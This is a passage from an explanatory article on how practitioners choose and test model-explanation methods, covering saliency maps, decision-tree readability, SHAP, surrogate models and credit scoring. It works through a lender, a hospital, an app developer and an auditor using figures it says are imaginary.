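Other checks support their criticism. On average, only 30% of the highlighting fell inside the area that the senior radiologist had marked, with a range from 6% to 80% across the five images. For the radiologists' own markings, the average was between 48% and 97%. The researchers also tested fidelity by blurring the images in stages. Blurring the areas that the map ranked highest had almost the same effect on the network's predictions as blurring the lowest-ranked areas. The maps therefore failed to show what the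 network relied on, as well as where the disease was.

In this case the radiologists' opinions and the technical checks agreed, which is some reason to take expert dislike seriously. But the study did not measure whether the maps changed anyone's diagnoses. Doctors who dislike a map might ignore it, which would do little harm beyond wasting time. They might also reject correct predictions because the map looked wrong. To find out, the researchers would need to compare diagnoses made with the network's output alone to diagnoses made with both the output and the map.

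The radiologists' reaction also shows that poor explanations can reduce trust in a good model. A hospital that added these maps to reassure its doctors could make them trust the network less. Their distrust may be justified, but a test on images from other hospitals would be a better basis for it than an unreliable map.

### How large a tree people can read

Practitioners usually measure a decision tree's readability by counting its leaves or levels. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, compared such measures with how well people used the trees. They asked 69 people, novices and experts in data analysis, 98 questions about trees. Most of the trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. In one task, people had to classify a case by following the tree. The researchers recorded how long each answer took and whether it was correct, and asked how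 difficult the question had been.

The property that mattered most was how far down the tree people had to read to answer the question. This depends on the question as well as the tree. Someone asking why the model refused one application has to follow only one path. An auditor looking for every way age can lead to a refusal has to read all the branches that test age, including the deepest.

A tree with more levels can therefore be easier to use than one with fewer. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, every case passes through three tests. In a chain-shaped tree with eight leaves, each test sends some cases straight to a leaf and passes the rest to the next test, so the longest path has seven tests. If half of the remaining cases leave at each test, the average case passes through only about two, although one case in 64 needs all seven.

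This may explain a finding that Babbar and colleagues cite from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues. People rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable, but among trees with the same number of leaves, they rated deeper ones higher. These ratings don't show that people answered questions about the deeper trees more accurately. Piltaver and colleagues propose measuring readability by a weighted sum of leaf depths. Weighting each depth by the share of cases that reach that leaf would give the average number of tests per case, which is more informative than the maximum depth when readers usually ask about single cases.

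A tree's leaf count also doesn't measure how complicated its tests are. *Literati* (2026) describes an algorithm that allows more complicated tests than a single threshold. On one dataset, its tree needed only 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. The smaller tree might be easier to read, but each test takes more effort to understand. Only a study with readers could show whether the smaller tree is easier for them overall.

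Changing the format may help more than removing a few leaves from a tree. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, trees and lists of rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students had to classify cases, check statements about a model and decide whether two models were equivalent. The results favoured decision tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case. The students had no experience with any of these formats, so people who use trees regularly might do better with trees.

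A practitioner can turn a small tree into a table without changing any of its predictions. The loan tree with three leaves, for example, becomes a table with three rows: income above 38, lower income with a missed payment, and lower income without one. If the tree has many leaves, the table gets long, and a reader has to search for the right row instead of following the tree's tests.

Even very small trees can put some readers off. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, one participant called the decision tree "the most logical one", but others had trouble with a tree with only two features and two levels. One said it was more like a program, and another thought it would be hard to explain to family because it was not in ordinary language. Participants suggested marking their own position on the tree so they could follow the features that mattered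 to them.

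## Four choices worked through

Fidelity, accuracy loss, cost and reader performance come in different units, so a practitioner who has measured all four still needs a way to turn them into a decision. One rule with five steps does this:

1. Discard any method that cannot answer the question, or that the input, the access or the contract rules out.
2. Write down the worst acceptable result on each criterion before measuring anything.
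3. Measure the remaining candidates and discard any that misses one of these levels.
4. If several candidates are left, choose the one that does best on the criterion that matters most to the readers.
5. If no candidate is left, use none of them.

If a measurement has a confidence interval, the less favourable end of the interval has to meet the level. A good method sometimes fails this requirement because the test was too small, and the remedy is then a larger test.

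Finance professionals seem to reason in a similar way. Evite and colleagues asked their interviewees to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, so weights based on their rankings would have understated its importance. One said a project without a budget would not go ahead, which makes cost a limit too. How long a method can take also depends on who is waiting. One interviewee on the development side was content to start a job in the evening and read the results in the morning, while another thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour.

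The figures in the four cases below are imaginary, except where a source is named.

### A lender that may replace its model

A lender receives 40,000 loan applications a year and refuses a tenth of them. It owes every refused applicant reasons. It currently uses XGBoost but is free to change models. Feature visualisation is unsuitable because the applicants want to know about their own refusal, and the data are a table. Three candidates remain:

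- a decision tree with 12 leaves that would replace XGBoost
- a surrogate tree with six leaves, distilled from XGBoost
- SHAP scores for XGBoost, which staff would put into words

The lender compares the candidate methods' fidelity on one scale by testing the reasons they give. It takes 2,000 past refusals and changes each application in the way the explanation implies would be enough for approval, then reruns the model that makes the decisions and counts how often the refusal becomes an approval. To measure reader performance, 400 volunteers for each method read an explanation and try to pick the change that would have led to approval.

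| | Level required | Tree replacing XGBoost | Surrogate | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: refusals whose reasons hold | At least 95% | 100% | 70% | 96% |
| Accuracy loss: extra errors per 1,000 | At most 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per explained refusal | At most €5 | €0.50 | €0.50 | €4 |
| Readers who pick the right change | At least 70% | 80% | 92% | 66% |

The lender chooses the tree, the only candidate that meets every level. On 10,000 test cases, the 95% interval for its accuracy loss runs from 1.4 to 10.6 extra errors per thousand. At the midpoint of six, the lender would make about 240 more wrong decisions a year.

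A larger accuracy loss could reverse the decision. If the tree made eight extra errors per thousand instead of six, the upper end of the interval would be about 12.7 and the tree would fail. The lender would then keep XGBoost and rewrite the SHAP notices until enough readers understood them.

A refusal notice based on SHAP can be clear and still omit the most useful reason. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a procedure for writing these notices, proposed by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related features into factors and uses a form of SHAP to divide among them the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

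In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. If the applicant needed a reduction of 3.5 for approval, correcting either listed factor alone would not be enough, but correcting her credit use would remove the full 4. If her file overstated her credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

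Shanklin and colleagues also argue for a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, although their example used a more favourable profile. The lender in this case would therefore compare refused applicants with people it had only just approved.

The German credit bureau SCHUFA has also moved to an interpretable model, though it uses a points table rather than a tree. It now offers a score from 100 to 999 that people can calculate themselves by adding up points for twelve criteria. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the points, and the twelve maximum values add up to 999. An identity check is worth 38 points, so someone with 740 points who hasn't had one can work out that it would bring them to 778, just inside the top class, which starts at 776.

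*SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet* (Vogt, 2026) reports that 83% of people stayed in the same class as under the old score for banks. This measures agreement between the scores, and doesn't show which one predicts repayment better. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) describes complaints from people whose rating fell although their finances had not changed. One wrote that the drop to "good" was neither transparent nor justified. People can add up their points without learning why a criterion earns the number it does.

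A readable score explains a refusal only if the lender based the refusal on it. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that, according to press research, SCHUFA also sells a separate mortgage score and gives some large customers data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. The lender in this case has to make sure that no other rule turns down applicants the tree has approved, or explain any rule that does.

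Replacing a model may take time too. According to SCHUFA's *are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about a quarter of the companies that had used its industry scores had switched to the new score, and banks generally need their supervisor's approval before switching.

### Why a weighted total is riskier

The lender could instead have converted each result into points and added them up. Suppose fidelity and reader performance each score one point per percentage point. Accuracy loss scores 100 points at zero extra errors and none at 12, and cost scores 100 points at zero euros and none at five.

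| | Tree replacing XGBoost | Surrogate | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 100 | 70 | 96 |
| Accuracy loss | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Reader performance | 80 | 92 | 66 |
| Average, equal weights | 80.0 | 88.0 | 70.5 |
| Average, double weight on fidelity | 84.0 | 84.4 | 75.6 |

The surrogate has the highest total score, even with double weight on fidelity. Yet its reasons would be wrong for 30% of refusals, or about 1,200 people a year. Its high score for reader performance makes this worse, because more people would understand the wrong reason and act on it. Checking each reason against XGBoost would catch the wrong ones, but those 1,200 people would then have no explanation.

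A published scoring scheme has the same weakness. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) rates five explanation methods for a bank's fraud detection system on a scale from 1 to 5. The total score weights compliance at 40%, ease of use at 40% and usefulness for developers at 20%. A surrogate tree came first with 3.90, ahead of SHAP with 3.82 and counterfactual explanations with 3.80.

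Fidelity makes up half of the developers' part, so it counts for only a tenth of the total. The developers rated the surrogate's fidelity at 4. If they had rated it 1, the lowest possible rating, its total would still have been 3.60, above LIME's 3.56.

Overall agreement would not reveal such a poor surrogate either, because the model they describe flags only about one transaction in a thousand.

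Mestre and colleagues rejected the surrogate for live use despite its score, because the bank has only 200 milliseconds per transaction and they considered surrogates suitable only for offline work. That reason is doubtful, since only growing the tree is slow. But they sensibly conclude that the scheme needs a yes-or-no test of feasibility alongside the points. It also needs a yes-or-no test of fidelity.

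Points can still help with the fourth step, when several candidates have met the required level on every criterion, because a high score on one can no longer make up for a failure on another.

### A hospital that has bought an X-ray classifier

A hospital has bought a classifier that looks for ten kinds of finding in chest X-rays. The hospital can run the network on its own computers but cannot change it. Radiologists want help deciding whether to believe the output for the scan in front of them. Feature visualisation doesn't explain the output for a particular scan, and a decision tree or readable distilled model would fail on raw pixels. That leaves saliency maps, so the hospital tries Grad-CAM and occlusion.

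Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and involving doctors only if a method passes all three. They leave the passing levels to each application. This order saves the doctors' time, but a faithful map of a flawed classifier can look implausible. A hospital that rejected the map for that reason might never discover the flaw. This hospital therefore measures fidelity before plausibility.

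| | Level required | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: overlap of maps after a slight rotation | At least 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Fidelity: fall in score from covering the marked area, minus the fall from covering a random one | At least 0.20 | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Plausibility: brightest point inside the radiologists' outline | At least 60% | 68% | Not tested |
| Accuracy loss | None | None | None |
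| Computing time per scan | At most 5 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Reader performance: findings missed | Fewer than with the output alone (15.0%) | 14.2% | Not tested |

Occlusion fails on consistency and time. Grad-CAM passes the technical tests, so the hospital runs a trial with two arms. In each arm, radiologists read 720 scans that contain a finding. They miss 108 findings with the output alone and 102 with the output and the map. If the readings are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in miss rate runs from 2.8 percentage points worse with the map to 4.5 points better. The map also adds 12 seconds to each reading.

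The hospital decides not to show the maps. The trial doesn't prove them useless, but they didn't meet the requirement the hospital had set beforehand, which was to reduce missed findings even at the less favourable end of the interval. They would have met it with 82 missed findings instead of 102.

Showing the maps anyway, in case they help, could do harm. Lago and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately incorrect computer marks made radiologists perform worse, and others in which biased explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy.

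All four methods have been ruled out, so the hospital returns to the question behind the request, which was when to believe the classifier's output. It runs the classifier on past scans with confirmed diagnoses and compares the results across scanners, findings and patient groups. The classifier detects 94% of collapsed lungs in patients who already have a chest drain, but only 71% in patients without one.

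This gives the radiologists more information than a map would. The hospital displays the classifier's output with its local error rates and instructs radiologists not to rely on a negative result for a collapsed lung if the patient has no drain. It sends scans with borderline scores to a second radiologist and asks the vendor to correct the fault. If all the error rates had been high, the hospital would have stopped using the classifier.

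### A developer looking for unwanted cues

A developer is about to release an app that recognises crop diseases from photographs. Some training photographs came from research stations, and the network may have learned to recognise a station's ruler or a researcher's glove instead of the disease. Decision trees and distilled models simple enough to read are unsuitable for pixel data, so the developer considers saliency maps of many photographs and feature visualisations of the output units.

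Nobody knows which cues the real network uses, so the developer trains 20 test networks, each with one planted cue. Only ten of the cues appear in the photographs that the testers will examine. The testers write down each cue they suspect, then add it to some photographs or remove it from others. They count a suspicion as confirmed only if the network's output changes.

| | Level required | Saliency maps | Feature visualisation | Both |
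|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: suspicions confirmed | At least 20% | 9 of 15 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 30 |
| Accuracy loss | None | None | None | None |
| Staff time per network | At most 8 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Reader performance: planted cues found | At least half | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Saliency maps and feature visualisation each reveal nine cues, but mostly different ones. Saliency maps reveal eight of the cues that are visible in the photographs and one that is not. Feature visualisation reveals three of the visible cues and six of those that are not. Only three cues are on both lists, so the two methods together reveal 15.

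Using both methods takes longer than using either alone, so the developer also checks whether the extra time explains the improvement. Testers who spend all five hours on saliency maps find ten cues, only one more than before, since extra maps do little to reveal a ruler that is in none of the photographs.

The developer uses both methods, but the margin is narrow. The 95% interval for 15 out of 20 is 51% to 91%. With 14, it would start at 46%, so one cue fewer would have reversed the decision and the developer would have needed another method, such as synthesising patches that cause a wrong answer. Since neither method reliably reveals a blur or a style, the developer also tests the network on blurred and recoloured photographs.

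The two methods are useful together because one covers cases that the other misses, and the tester can check suspicions from either by editing the photographs. Averaging their results would lose this advantage. If the tester had investigated only the cues seen with both methods, they would have found only three of the 20.

Another way to combine methods is to give each reader a different one. Mestre and colleagues propose this for their fraud detection system. SHAP would explain every transaction in less than 50 milliseconds. Counterfactual explanations take about 100 milliseconds, so the bank would produce them only when a customer disputes a blocked payment or an analyst reviews it. Each week, a new surrogate tree would describe the whole model for auditors.

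This arrangement matches methods to questions well, but nobody has shown that it works in a bank. The system is a representative profile rather than a real deployment, and the ratings come from the literature and expert judgement. Each part would also have to meet its own minimum levels, so accurate SHAP scores for analysts would not make up for a weekly surrogate that misled the auditors.

### An auditor who can only send queries

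A housing association buys scores for rental applicants from a vendor and turns down anyone who scores below 50. Its auditor wants to know whether gaps in employment count against applicants, and whether the effect depends on age. The contract allows 20,000 queries and gives no access to the model's weights.

With query access alone, the remaining options are a surrogate model and SHAP. But at 1,000 queries per explanation, the contract would cover SHAP scores for only 20 applicants, far too few to compare age groups.

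The auditor trains a surrogate tree on 10,000 queries and measures its fidelity on another 6,000, which leaves 4,000 for checking hypotheses drawn from the tree. The fidelity test covers 600 accepted and 600 rejected applicants from each of five age groups. The auditor's colleagues then use the tree to make 300 predictions about the service.

| | Level required | Surrogate tree | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
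| Fidelity: agreement in the worst group | At least 90% | 93% | Not tested |
| Accuracy loss | None | None | None |
| Queries needed | At most 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 million for 1,000 applicants |
| Reader performance: correct predictions | At least 75% | 84% | Not tested |

The auditor chooses the surrogate because the 95% interval for its agreement in the worst group starts at 91%. If agreement there had been 92% instead of 93%, the interval would have started just below 90% and the surrogate would have failed. The auditor would then have spent the remaining queries on direct comparisons, without a tree to help choose them.

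One branch of the tree rejects applicants under 30 who have been out of work for more than six months. To check it, the auditor submits 2,000 applications twice, once with an employment gap of that length and once without. The gap turns an acceptance into a rejection for 180 of the 1,000 applicants under 30, but for only 20 of the 1,000 older ones.

These comparisons are the evidence for the audit report. They come directly from the vendor's service, so they hold even if the surrogate is wrong elsewhere. But the auditor may never investigate an effect that the surrogate tree missed, so the report should list the features the auditor checked directly and avoid claiming that the service has no other faults.

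### What to record and when to choose again

A practitioner should record the choice in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Lago and colleagues' scorecard is a good starting point. Its descriptive part covers the method and software, the intended readers and task, the known failures, and how the developers tested the explanations. Its quantitative part gives the results on each criterion.

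The record should also contain some things that explain the decision itself:

- the version of the model and the dates of the test data
- the minimum levels, with the date on which someone set them
- the rejected candidates and the level that each one missed
- the number that would have reversed the decision

The dates let a reviewer confirm that nobody adjusted the levels to suit the results. Recording the rejected candidates can save work later. For example, if a new version of occlusion gives steadier maps, the hospital can see from the record that the method must also become faster. The reversing number shows which measurement to watch most closely.

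Some changes call for a new choice, but they don't all require repeating every test.

| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Someone retrains the model, or the vendor updates it | Fidelity and accuracy; also the reader test if the explanations look different |
| The data change | Fidelity and accuracy on recent cases, separately for each important group |
| A new group of readers uses the explanations | The reader test, after setting a level for that group |
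| The law, the contract or the access changes | The whole procedure from the first step |

Retraining can make earlier findings out of date even when overall accuracy stays the same. The lender's new tree might have 20 leaves instead of 12, and the volunteers' 80% figure would no longer apply. A vendor may update a service without telling its customers, so the auditor should save 200 applications with their scores and resubmit them regularly. If any score changes, the surrogate describes an old version of the service. The next contract should allow enough queries for these checks.

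Changes in the data are easier to miss because the model itself stays the same. Evite and colleagues interviewed someone who described checking a model's errors every quarter to catch problems such as a dip in the input data. Fraud detection may need more frequent checks. Mestre and colleagues point out that fraudsters adapt to the system, which can make both a surrogate and average SHAP scores out of date. At the hospital, a new scanner would be a reason to measure the local error rates again.

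An explanation can fail with new readers even if the model and the data stay the same. If the lender starts sending its notices to small businesses as well as individuals, the reasons will be as faithful as before. But the 80% figure came from volunteers reading about personal loans, so the lender would have to test the notices with business owners before relying on it.
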